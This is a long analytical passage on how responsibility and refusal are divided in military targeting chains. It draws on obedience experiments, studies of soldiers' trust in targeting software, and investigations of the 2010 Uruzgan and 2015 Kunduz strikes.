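People who can stop unlawful strikes can also stop lawful ones by mistake. Suppose each of the five people wrongly refuses 5 percent of lawful strikes, again independently. The probability that all five consent to a lawful strike is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, so together they block about 23 percent of lawful strikes. Blocking a lawful strike may endanger troops, or civilians if the target was a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. The 5 percent does not include lawful attacks that a commander chooses to withhold.

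The balance also depends on how many of the proposed strikes are unlawful. If 50 out of 1,000 are, five people who can each veto a strike would stop about 34 unlawful strikes and 215 lawful ones. If it took two refusals to stop a strike, they would stop about 13 unlawful strikes and 21 lawful ones. The second rule lets about 194 more lawful strikes go ahead, but also about 21 more unlawful ones. Which rule is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and on whether a refusal cancels a strike or only delays it for a further check.

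Commanders therefore have a legitimate reason to want interchangeable shooters. With three batteries, a mistaken refusal by one rarely prevents a lawful strike. But a justified refusal is just as easy to bypass, because the commander asks the next battery.

### Who is answerable for a shared killing?

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* that people who act together are jointly responsible for what they do. Each individual is responsible and shares that responsibility with the others. On this view, if five people each contribute to an attack on a clinic, all five are answerable for it, even though the analyst did not fire, the gunner did not choose the target, and the commander relied on both.

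In Miller's example, a soldier sees a man digging in the distance and reports that he is laying a bomb. A drone crew watches the man from several angles, and its analysts correctly conclude that he is laying a bomb. The crew's commander orders the operator to fire, and the operator kills the man. Miller regards the killing as a joint action by the soldier, analysts, commander and operator. They share moral responsibility for it, and each is also responsible for doing their own job properly.

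Others in the chain remain responsible even when a commander orders the strike. Miller says that analysts should reach independent judgements about a target, even though a commander confirms and acts on them. The operator freely chooses to "pull the trigger" and should not do so if the attack would be unlawful, although the operator's share of responsibility may be smaller. Military organisations can write joint duties into these roles and discipline people who neglect those duties.

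Miller extends the argument to autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, of the danger are responsible if they deploy such a weapon and it causes unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller therefore denies that these weapons leave a gap in moral responsibility, though he allows there may be a legal one.

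This answers the claim that a shared task leaves nobody responsible, but it does not show that everyone in the chain is to blame. In the drone example, everyone knows the operation's purpose, and the identification is correct. Devitt (2022) argues that people are morally blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide for themselves. People who were misinformed are not to blame unless they avoided learning the truth. Devitt also warns that the public may punish operators after civilian deaths while the people who built and maintained the system escape. In the attack on the clinic, the gunner might be blameless, while someone who knew that the file was out of date, or who set up a chain in which nobody had to check it, might be to blame.

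Expecting to be held responsible can also make people more likely to refuse. In the volunteer's dilemma, U is how much better off each person is if the strike does not go ahead. Suppose that expecting to answer personally for the deaths doubles U, while what each person loses by refusing stays the same. The chance that none of the five refuses then falls from 0.18 to about 0.07. This can work only for people who know enough to recognise that the strike is unlawful. A gunner who had seen only the false grid reference would face the same punishment but be no better able to avoid it.

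## What do experiments show about people who hold only part of a lethal decision?

The model of the clinic strike used invented refusal rates, but psychologists have measured real ones, mostly by asking volunteers to give other people electric shocks. Some found that people who only pass on an order obey more readily than people who have to carry it out. Other researchers have tested how soldiers and officer cadets respond to advice about a target when it comes from software rather than a colleague. These researchers have not found the uncritical trust in machines that many lawyers expect, but their experiments leave out much of what makes refusal hard in a real headquarters.

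### Passing on an order

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, and the man was Milgram's accomplice. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. In another version, the volunteer did only supporting tasks while another accomplice pressed the switches. Milgram reported in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that 37 of 40 volunteers in this version took part to the end.

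In Milgram's experiments, 14 of 40 people refused when they had to give the shocks themselves, but only three of 40 refused when they were helping someone else to do it. An imagery analyst or a weapons specialist is in much the same position as the helpers. Suppose that four of the five people in the clinic strike refuse as rarely as the helpers, and the gunner refuses as often as the people who gave the shocks. If any one of the five can stop the strike and they decide independently, the chance that someone does so is about 0.52. If all five refused as often as the gunner, it would be about 0.88. Soldiers are unlikely to refuse at exactly these rates, but a chain made up mostly of helpers may be a weaker safeguard than one would expect from its length.

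In a 1974 experiment with Australian students, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann had some students pass the experimenter's orders to a person at the switches and others give the shocks themselves. Of those who passed on orders, 54 percent obeyed to the end, compared with 28 percent of those who gave the shocks. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues cite earlier experiments as evidence that intermediaries obey orders to hurt someone more readily than the people who inflict the harm.

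Milgram also tested what happens when other people refuse. He sat the volunteer beside two supposed fellow volunteers, who quit the experiment one after the other. This time 36 of 40 real volunteers stopped before the highest voltage. They had seen the others refuse without anything terrible happening to them. In the example of the three interchangeable artillery batteries, a crew would get this encouragement only if it heard that another crew had already refused, and a commander can prevent that by quietly passing the task to the next battery.

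### Who feels responsible?

Milgram's experiments showed that people obeyed but could not show what obeying did to their sense of responsibility. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has studied this with volunteers who know that the shocks are real. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent was free to choose and earned five cents each time she gave the victim a painful shock. In the other, the commander chose and told the agent which key to press, and both earned five cents per shock.

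The women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders, an average of 31.6 out of a possible 60, than they gave as free agents, 29.2. This difference is only just statistically significant. Free agents rated their responsibility at 89 percent and commanders rated theirs at 81.5 percent, so commanders accepted responsibility for what they had ordered. Agents under orders rated theirs at only 41 percent.

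The researchers also used an indirect measure. People tend to judge the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they feel they caused it, so the women estimated the time between the agent's key press and a tone that sounded at the same moment as any shock. Agents judged the delay to be 437 milliseconds on average when they had chosen freely and 487 when they had followed orders. Commanders gave almost the same estimate whether they had given the order or just watched. Caspar and colleagues conclude that when one person orders another to cause harm, neither fully feels that they caused it. However, the commanders' own ratings suggest otherwise, and an estimate of a few hundred milliseconds is weak evidence about whether someone would call off a strike.

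The 2022 study added the role that most resembles the middle of an engagement chain. Forty volunteers worked in pairs, one as the victim and the other in a brain scanner. The person in the scanner sometimes decided freely whether an agent should give a shock, and sometimes had to pass on the experimenter's order. The agent, either a person or a simple robot, always obeyed.

| Role | Felt responsibility, 2018 | Felt responsibility, 2022 |
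|---|---|---|
| Chooses and gives the shock | 89% | Not tested |
| Orders another person to give it | 81.5% | 81% |
| Orders a robot to give it | Not tested | 82% |
| Passes on someone else's order | Not tested | 56% |
| Gives the shock under orders | 41% | Not tested |

The two studies used different volunteers, so the gap between 56 and 41 percent may not mean much. The fall from about 80 percent to 56 is more reliable because the same people gave both ratings, but it did not lead to more shocks. When volunteers could choose freely, they ordered an average of 24.3 shocks in 60 rounds, or about 41 percent of the time. As intermediaries, they passed on an average of 24.6 of the 30 orders to give a shock, or 82 percent. The totals were similar partly because the experimenter ordered shocks in only half the rounds. If the experimenter had ordered a shock in every round, volunteers might have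 done considerably more harm than they would have chosen to do.

Ten of the 40 volunteers refused to pass on at least some orders to give a shock, so relaying orders does not make everyone compliant. Each refusal cost the volunteer five cents, and nobody could punish them.

The scans gave a less certain result. When the volunteers watched the victim's hand twitch, the brain areas that respond to other people's pain reacted about equally whether the volunteers had commanded the shock or passed on the order. Some of these reactions were weaker than in an earlier experiment in which people pressed the shock button themselves. Only 23 scans were usable, so Caspar and colleagues could have detected only a large difference between commanders and intermediaries.

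The robot made no clear difference to the number of shocks or to the commanders' sense of responsibility. This mildly eases the fear that commanders will feel less responsible when a machine does the shooting. But unlike a robot, a human agent outside the laboratory can refuse, so replacing the human with a robot may make a strike harder to stop even if the commander feels just as responsible.

### Do soldiers refuse less often than civilians?

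Most of the volunteers in these studies were civilians. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*. Each participant lay in a scanner and heard an experimenter order a shock in 80 rounds and no shock in 40. Participants then repeated the task with a different measurement. The supposed victim was working with the researchers and felt no pain, but the hand visibly twitched.

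In pilot studies for this experiment, nobody disobeyed. The participants thought that disobeying would spoil the research. The researchers therefore added a statement that participants were "not obliged to follow my instructions" and that the decision was ultimately theirs. They saw enough refusals to study only after this change. The pilot participants could have refused by pressing the other button, but they did not think they were supposed to.

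Even with this permission, the cadets disobeyed less often than the civilians. They also behaved more alike. Fewer of them refused nearly every order to harm, and none gave shocks against instructions. Cadets who refused often gave moral reasons or mentioned their education, and they reported more guilt and sadness. The result fits the idea that military life makes obedience more of a habit, but does not prove it. People who choose a military career may already differ from those who don't. The cadets' earnings also went to charities of their choice, which may have made the shocks seem more acceptable to some of them.

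Cadets who disobeyed had a weaker sense of having caused the result than civilians who disobeyed, according to their estimates of the delay between key press and tone. An earlier study, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), found a weak sense of agency among junior cadets whether they chose freely or followed orders. Both studies compared separate groups rather than following people through their training, so neither can show whether the training caused the difference.

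### People who take part in executions

The shock experiments last an hour or two, and the victim goes home afterwards. Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo studied people whose divided work ended in a real death. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005) reports their survey of 246 staff at prisons in three southern US states. Some belonged to the teams that carried out executions, some supported the families of the victims and of the condemned prisoner, and others were guards who had no part in executions.

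Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off the self-reproach that would normally restrain them. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a higher purpose, that someone else is responsible, or that the victim is less than fully human. Members of the execution teams were the most likely to agree with statements that justified executions on moral and economic grounds, denied personal responsibility or dehumanised the prisoner. The staff who supported the families were the least likely to agree, and the uninvolved guards were in between.

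The survey compared people at one point in time, so it cannot show whether taking part in executions changed them. Wardens may have picked staff who already approved of the death penalty, or staff who disapproved may have asked for other duties. A person can also agree with a lawful execution without having lost their conscience. The comparison with the support staff is still interesting, because they also took part in the process but their work brought them close to the people it hurt. In targeting, the analysts who watch a place for hours are usually closer to the people a strike hurts than those who approve it are.

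### What lawyers expect of people who take advice from software

If people feel less responsible when a human superior makes the decision, they might also feel less responsible when a machine recommends it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this moral buffering in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* A person who relies on the software can blame it, or the commanders who authorised its use, if the strike goes wrong. The temptation to shift blame is likely to be greatest when the decision is most painful.

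Legal and ethical writers usually call the problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that software which recommends targets may let people offload decisions about who lives or dies, and that the way it presents a recommendation can lead them to take its assessment for granted. An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* lists automation bias among the notable challenges of military AI. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) criticise the common view that such systems add to human judgement without influencing it.

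Diplomats share this concern. A 2023 political declaration on military AI calls for training to reduce automation bias, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The UN expert group's 2025 draft text includes a similar measure.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, means trusting advice less because a machine gave it, and it has received much less attention in this literature. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, complains that writers have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although hardly anyone has tested it on soldiers. He helped to run the largest such test so far.

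### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shereshevsky, the political scientist Michael Gross and the security researcher Ryan Shandler ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in real targeting. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer to software because it seemed objective, or would prefer human analysts because the software had limits and nobody could hold it accountable. They published the results in *Black Box Warfare* (2026).

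Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on target information from either the software or human intelligence officers. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people, and the gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment gave participants more detail about the evidence. A reader who summarised the paper in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) says they saw three pieces of source data for each strike. According to the paper's abstract, such explanations reduced the aversion to the software, while Shereshevsky writes that they eliminated the gap.

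Shereshevsky attributes the aversion to people's frequent reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The gap might widen as civilian harm increases, even if nobody's opinion of the software changes. Suppose, for example, that an officer thinks human analysts are right about 90 percent of targets and the software about 85 percent.

- If few civilians are at risk, the officer may want to be 80 percent sure before approving. Both sources meet that standard, so it makes no difference which one the advice comes from.
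- If many civilians are at risk, the officer may want to be 88 percent sure. Now only the analysts' advice is good enough.
- If the software shows the evidence behind its recommendation, the officer's confidence in it may rise from 85 to 89 percent, and the officer approves the strike whichever source recommended it.

An officer can also imagine how an analyst reached a conclusion, even without asking. An unexplained recommendation from software may be based on a good satellite picture or on a wrong address, and the officer cannot tell which. Showing the source data removes some of this uncertainty. That would explain the second experiment's result without assuming that people simply dislike machines.

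The explanations made people more willing to approve the software's strikes, which is an improvement only if the strikes were good ones. The abstract says that explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, which is a better sign. But the software could recommend striking the depot where displaced families have moved in, and support this with three true facts: armoured vehicles parked there last week, there are fuel tanks outside, and a phone call mentioned repairs. The officer would feel better informed and be more likely to approve, even though the explanation left out the line of washing. A review cited in the West Point study warns that explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust.

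The comparison with human analysts also limits what "no automation bias" can mean here. Suppose an officer approves 95 out of 100 recommendations from analysts and 90 out of 100 from software. The officer is averse to the software by this measure, but if 20 of the software's recommendations were wrong, at least ten wrong strikes would still go ahead. People can give both sources too little scrutiny, and a study that compares the two would not necessarily reveal it.

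In the summary on Schneier on Security, the same reader writes that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. So the chance that someone will refuse a strike may depend on who is on duty, as well as on the source of the advice.

### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

The Israeli researchers compared people's willingness to approve a strike, whereas Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a task with a right answer so they could check whether people followed bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy by checking the wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail against a guide. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public aged 25 or under, all with some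 university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

After five practice rounds, participants saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

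The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but whether it was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. In rounds where the algorithm was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

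Even rates this low could matter in a large campaign. If software made 1,000 identifications and 100 were wrong, people who followed bad advice as often as the cadets would accept eight of the errors. The errors were also unusually easy to resist in the experiment, because everyone had looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who approves a list of forty targets has usually seen the label before forming any opinion.

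Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they treat as algorithm aversion. The figure probably exaggerates that aversion, because they counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave any advice, so it probably includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the algorithm agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers warn that they cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own judgement.

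The comparison with the public calls for caution for other reasons too. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but the two surveys were also three years apart, and AI changed rapidly in that time. The cadets had more education about AI and were more worried about its dangers, but the experiment cannot show whether their training made them more careful.

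Ignoring correct advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Algorithm aversion prevents a strike only when the software recommends one. If the software identifies the target as civilian, the same distrust removes a reason to stop.

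### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian Army funded experiments in which participants had to decide whether to shoot. In 2024, Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner who controlled a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 video clips of around 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

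The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a phone or a camera in others. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software. Neither kind of label had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision.

In one series of clips, participants were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. In the camera clips, a wrong decision meant shooting someone who was no threat. An accurate label might have helped, but participants appear to have relied on what they saw. If so, the software would have failed to protect civilians even when its labels were correct.

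The result is less surprising given that participants were told the labels could be wrong. The clips also showed them the person they might shoot, so they needed the software less than someone reading a target file would. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the second series of clips at higher resolution, for example, the estimated benefit of correct labels was 0.44 on the statistical scale the researchers used, with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. Dobos and colleagues therefore call for more research rather than claiming that labels never matter.

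The three studies therefore differ on how much attention military people pay to software. The Israeli personnel trusted it less than human analysts, the American cadets treated the two about equally, and the Australian trainees seemed to take no notice of it. None of the studies found that military people deferred more to a machine than to a person. This counts against a general claim that they will accept whatever a computer recommends, although none of the experiments tested the conditions in which lawyers most fear such deference.

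### Conditions the experiments leave out

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian clips add up to about four minutes of video. Nobody had time to become tired or bored, or to build up trust in the software, as they might over long shifts with many targets. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was wrong about as often as it was right. An officer whose software has been right about the last ninety targets may look much less carefully at the next one.

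Fatigue and pressure can also produce quick approvals without any special trust in machines. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* discusses reports that people there checked targets for less than a minute, and attributes this to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tired analysts. Those reports are consistent with the Israeli experiments, since an officer may distrust the software and still approve its target because another thirty are waiting. That officer might have approved a human analyst's list just as quickly, so the reports do not prove automation bias.

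Participants always received something to accept or reject. Kahn and colleagues point out that they therefore could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. For example, an operator may not look for a school if the software normally marks schools and has not marked one. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) raises the related problem that software may decide which options reach a commander. Even a commander who carefully questions every suggested target may never learn of a less harmful one that the software ranked too low to show. To test this, researchers would have to compare the choices people make from a full set of options with those they make from the software's selection.

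A person in an engagement chain may face both uncertain evidence and superiors who want the strike, but the experiments test these problems separately. In the shock experiments, an authority gives an order, but participants know exactly what will happen if they obey. In the software experiments, the evidence is uncertain, but nobody with power over the participants' careers is pressing them to approve. An analyst with a vague doubt about a label has weaker grounds for refusing than someone who can see a victim's hand twitch, and far more to lose than five cents. Kahn and colleagues add that a military's own procedures could call for more trust in software than it deserves. An officer who followed such a procedure would not be showing automation bias, but the result for the people at the target would be the same.

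Even in the experiments on chains of command, only one or two people made real choices. The intermediary in Caspar's 2022 study gave orders to an agent who always obeyed, and the software studies tested people one at a time. These experiments therefore cannot settle the dispute between Sagan and Bunn about how much less carefully people work when others are also checking. They also cannot show how often people in a sequence hold back from refusing in the hope that a colleague will refuse, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

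Researchers could test this by giving officers a target file that still describes the clinic as an ammunition store, with a recent photograph they can choose to open. Some officers would believe they were the only check, and others that four colleagues would review the same file. If fewer officers opened the photograph when they expected colleagues to review the file, the researchers could measure how much scrutiny each extra check removes. They could then send the file through five real people in turn, with a superior waiting for the answer, and count how often anyone stops the strike.

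## What happened when crews and analysts had doubts before a strike?

In two American attacks in Afghanistan, someone in the engagement chain noticed a serious problem before anyone fired. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, video analysts saw children in a convoy that US forces had taken for Taliban fighters. In the city of Kunduz in October 2015, a gunship's sensor operator found that his coordinates led to a different compound from the one his crew was preparing to attack. Both attacks went ahead and killed civilians. Military investigators later traced who had known what, so the cases show what can happen outside the laboratory when someone has doubts about a strike, superiors want it to go ahead, and nobody has all the information.

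### Uruzgan, February 2010

Shortly after midnight on 21 February, helicopters landed a small US special forces team and its Afghan partners near the village of Khod. Before dawn, two SUVs and a pickup truck packed with people were three and a half miles away and approaching, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, and people travelling to medical appointments or taking their children to see relatives.

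*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) describes how Americans in several places watched the convoy for more than four hours, trying to decide whether it was hostile. A crew in Nevada flew a Predator drone above it, and video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, studied the drone's video. A headquarters outside Kabul also had the video. The Army captain commanding the ground force could order an attack, but he depended on what others told him about the vehicles. According to Huffington Post's *Kill Chain*, the ground force's only link to the Nevada crew was a sergeant who guided aircraft by radio, and that crew was the only link to the analysts in Florida.

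At 5.31 a.m. the commander of an AC-130 gunship overhead warned that he had fuel for only about five more minutes unless he received a fire mission. The captain thought the convoy was still too far away and at first decided to "let things unfold", according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The sergeant added that they needed positive identification before anyone could drop a bomb. The gunship's commander later told investigators, "We knew that as soon as we left they would be in greater danger", referring to the soldiers on the ground. Once the gunship had gone, the Predator pilot told his crew that it was now up to them. The commander and the pilot both seem to have felt strongly responsible for the soldiers they were protecting, rather than for the people in the convoy.

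The analysts in Florida saw children in the convoy and warned about them. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that the official inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, also found that two children had been visible before the strike. The inquiry concluded that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles held civilians.

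None of the warning reached the crews of the attacking helicopters. Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015) quotes an account of what they heard: there was positive identification of at least three weapons and 21 "military-aged males", and they were clear to engage. Nobody mentioned adolescents or children. The description of a person can change from "child" to "adolescent" to "military-aged male" without anyone deliberately lying, because the age of a small figure on drone video may be hard to judge. But "military-aged male" describes only sex and approximate age, and three weapons among 21 men are weak evidence that all of them were fighters.

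Accounts differ on how much the captain knew. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* states that both the captain and the Predator pilot disregarded the analysts' warnings. McHale put more of the blame on the people who informed the captain. He wrote, as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, that the crew's reporting "deprived the ground force commander of vital information", and that command posts failed to give the captain evidence that the vehicles were no threat. Both accounts could be right if the captain heard of possible adolescents rather than children, because that warning would have been much easier to dismiss.

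The captain also took ambiguous news as confirmation of a threat. According to Dead Wild Roses, when the convoy turned away from his soldiers, he concluded that the enemy was manoeuvring and that the vehicles carried an important Taliban figure. If driving either towards or away from the soldiers counted as threatening, the people in the convoy could do little to show that they were harmless.

A warning from the analysts in Florida had to pass through the Predator crew, the sergeant and the captain, in that order, to reach the helicopter crews. If each of these four handovers had an 80 percent chance of passing the warning on intact, it would reach the helicopter crews only about 41 percent of the time (0.8^4). Adding people who can only relay a warning makes it more likely to be lost, whereas adding people in the earlier model of the clinic strike helped because each could stop the attack.

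More analysts would not have solved this. The commander in Florida had doubled every position during the mission because he wanted more people watching. As Geographical Imaginations points out, the extra people still had the same narrow field of view and the same single line to Nevada.

The helicopter crews controlled the weapons but lacked enough information to doubt the attack, which is one of the six conditions for an effective opportunity to refuse. The analysts had reason to doubt it but could not pause the strike, or even speak directly to the captain.

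The attack killed at least 15 people, and perhaps as many as 23. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six US officers and ordered a review of counterinsurgency training, according to *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010). McHale also criticised commanders for taking nearly 12 hours to report "ample evidence" of civilian casualties. They were seeking confirmation, and so demanded more certainty before acknowledging the civilian deaths than they had before the attack.

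### Kunduz, October 2015

At the end of September 2015, the Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000. US special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and held the police headquarters. On the night of 2 October, another Afghan unit set out to clear an Afghan intelligence service compound that the American ground commander believed the Taliban controlled. He was about 500 metres from the compound and could not see it. An AC-130 gunship was on its way to support his troops.

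A trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) was about 400 metres from the compound. MSF had emailed the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan authorities on 29 September, and US forces had listed it as a protected site a year earlier. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2015), at least 35 people had received its location by email. The gunship's crew did not have this information. They had taken off 69 minutes early without charts of protected sites, and the aircraft's data link failed before an email with the information could reach them.

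Soon after arriving, the gunship moved away to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate. The ground commander's air controller then radioed the coordinates of the intelligence compound, but they led the crew's television sensor operator to an open field. He searched nearby and found a large complex about 300 metres away, which was the hospital.

Later the gunship returned to a position directly overhead. The sensor operator entered the coordinates again, and this time they led to the right compound. He described it to the crew and asked them to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot did not respond. The navigator then told the controller that the coordinates had led to a field, which had been true only from the earlier position. He did not mention that they now led to a second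 compound.

This was one of several doubts that the crew raised in the 68 minutes before they fired:

| What the crew were unsure about | What they did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the large complex was the target | Asked the controller | He confirmed it 15 seconds later |
| Why the coordinates now led to another compound | The sensor operator told his own crew | The controller never heard about it |
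| Which compound matched the description | Asked which side the arched gate was on | "North", which fitted the hospital but not the real target |
| What "soften the target" meant | Asked the controller | Destroy anything that might impede the Afghan force |
| Whether the people below were armed | Looked for weapons | They saw none, but did not tell the controller |
| Which rules permitted the attack | Asked the controller | Self-defence, including defence of partner forces |
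| Which building to hit | Asked him to confirm the T-shaped one | "Affirm" |

The crew thought about their orders and asked questions, but the people who answered knew less about the target than they did. An Afghan officer described the intelligence compound, an interpreter passed the description to the ground commander, and the controller read it to the crew. Neither the commander nor the controller could see the place, and neither said so. The controller referred to the building that "your sensor is on right now", which suggested that he was watching the gunship's video, so the crew could reasonably have thought he was checking what they saw against what he could see himself.

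Some of the questions were also leading. Asking someone to confirm the T-shaped building is a poor check if that person cannot see any building. The navigator never read out the coordinates of the complex the crew were watching. Anyone who compared them with the original coordinates would have found the mismatch. Another crew member sent the complex's coordinates to headquarters less than a minute before the first shot, but nobody there acknowledged the message.

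The wrong answer to the crew's question about the gate did the most damage, because it removed a reasonable doubt. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the intelligence compound had a vehicle gate only on the south. One crew member later wrote that the description had left them, in effect, "100% certain" that they were looking at the right place.

The gunship's crew still had good reason not to fire. The ground commander told investigators that he had heard heavy gunfire and believed the Afghan convoy was under attack near its objective. An Afghan officer had also urged him to strike at once. But the crew could see the convoy about nine kilometres from the objective, with nobody shooting at it. They had also seen nine people behaving normally in a well-lit compound. There was no need to hurry, and the aircraft had recently refuelled. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan concluded that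 the commander could not reasonably have believed what he claimed, and that the pilot's decision to fire was also unreasonable.

The pilot therefore had the time, authority and information to refuse, even though he did not know that the building was a hospital. The sensor operator, who had found the crucial discrepancy, had no effective way to pause the attack. His report did not oblige anyone to hold fire until they had explained why there were two compounds. Under the broader reading of the duty to suspend an attack, the discrepancy was enough to require the crew to stop and ask about it directly.

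The investigators considered the main failure to be one of distinction. Neither commander had established that the building was a military objective, so there was no lawful military advantage to weigh against the harm to civilians. The investigators added that the attack would have been disproportionate to any threat the crew had observed, even if the target had been lawful.

### Nineteen minutes after the first call

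The gunship opened fire at 2.08 a.m. At 2.19 an MSF representative in Kabul phoned an officer with the American-led forces and told him that an airstrike was hitting the hospital. The officer informed his operations centre, where staff called the gunship's crew and asked what they were shooting at. The staff seem to have assumed at first that the hospital was south of the target, because they asked the crew to verify that the firing had not affected it. The crew replied that all their fire had landed in and around the T-shaped building, and nobody at the operations centre ordered them to stop.

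The investigation found that headquarters realised at 2.25 that the target was a hospital. In its narrative, an officer announced this at 2.33, after phoning MSF back to check the location. The gunship had fired 211 rounds by the time the order to cease fire reached it at 2.38. On this timeline, nearly two-thirds of the attack took place after MSF's first call. Staff could have ordered a pause while they worked out where the shells were landing, but they investigated while the crew kept firing.

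MSF believes the attack lasted much longer. In its initial review, MSF (2015) estimated about an hour, and some witnesses said an hour and a quarter. Its log includes a text message at 2.56 insisting that the strikes stop, and a reply three minutes later from the American-led headquarters: "I'll do my best, praying for you all". The gunship's recordings are strong evidence of when its crew fired, but they do not explain why hospital staff remembered the strikes continuing until about three o'clock. Even on the shorter American timeline, the people who heard MSF's warning had far more time than they needed to order a pause.

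The US investigation counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) later put the toll at 42 killed, including 14 of its staff.

The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* lists suspensions, reprimands, counselling, retraining and one officer's removal from command. Boards also reviewed whether three aircrew members should keep their flight certification. Commanders chose administrative penalties because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed to them. They accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but did not consider the violations war crimes, a term they said typically covers intentional attacks on civilians or protected places.

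The public report blacks out the names, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sensor operator who questioned the target was among those disciplined. If he was, crews may conclude that raising a doubt offers little protection when they then go along with the strike. They might also press their doubts harder, or keep them off the recording.

### How ordinary work divides responsibility

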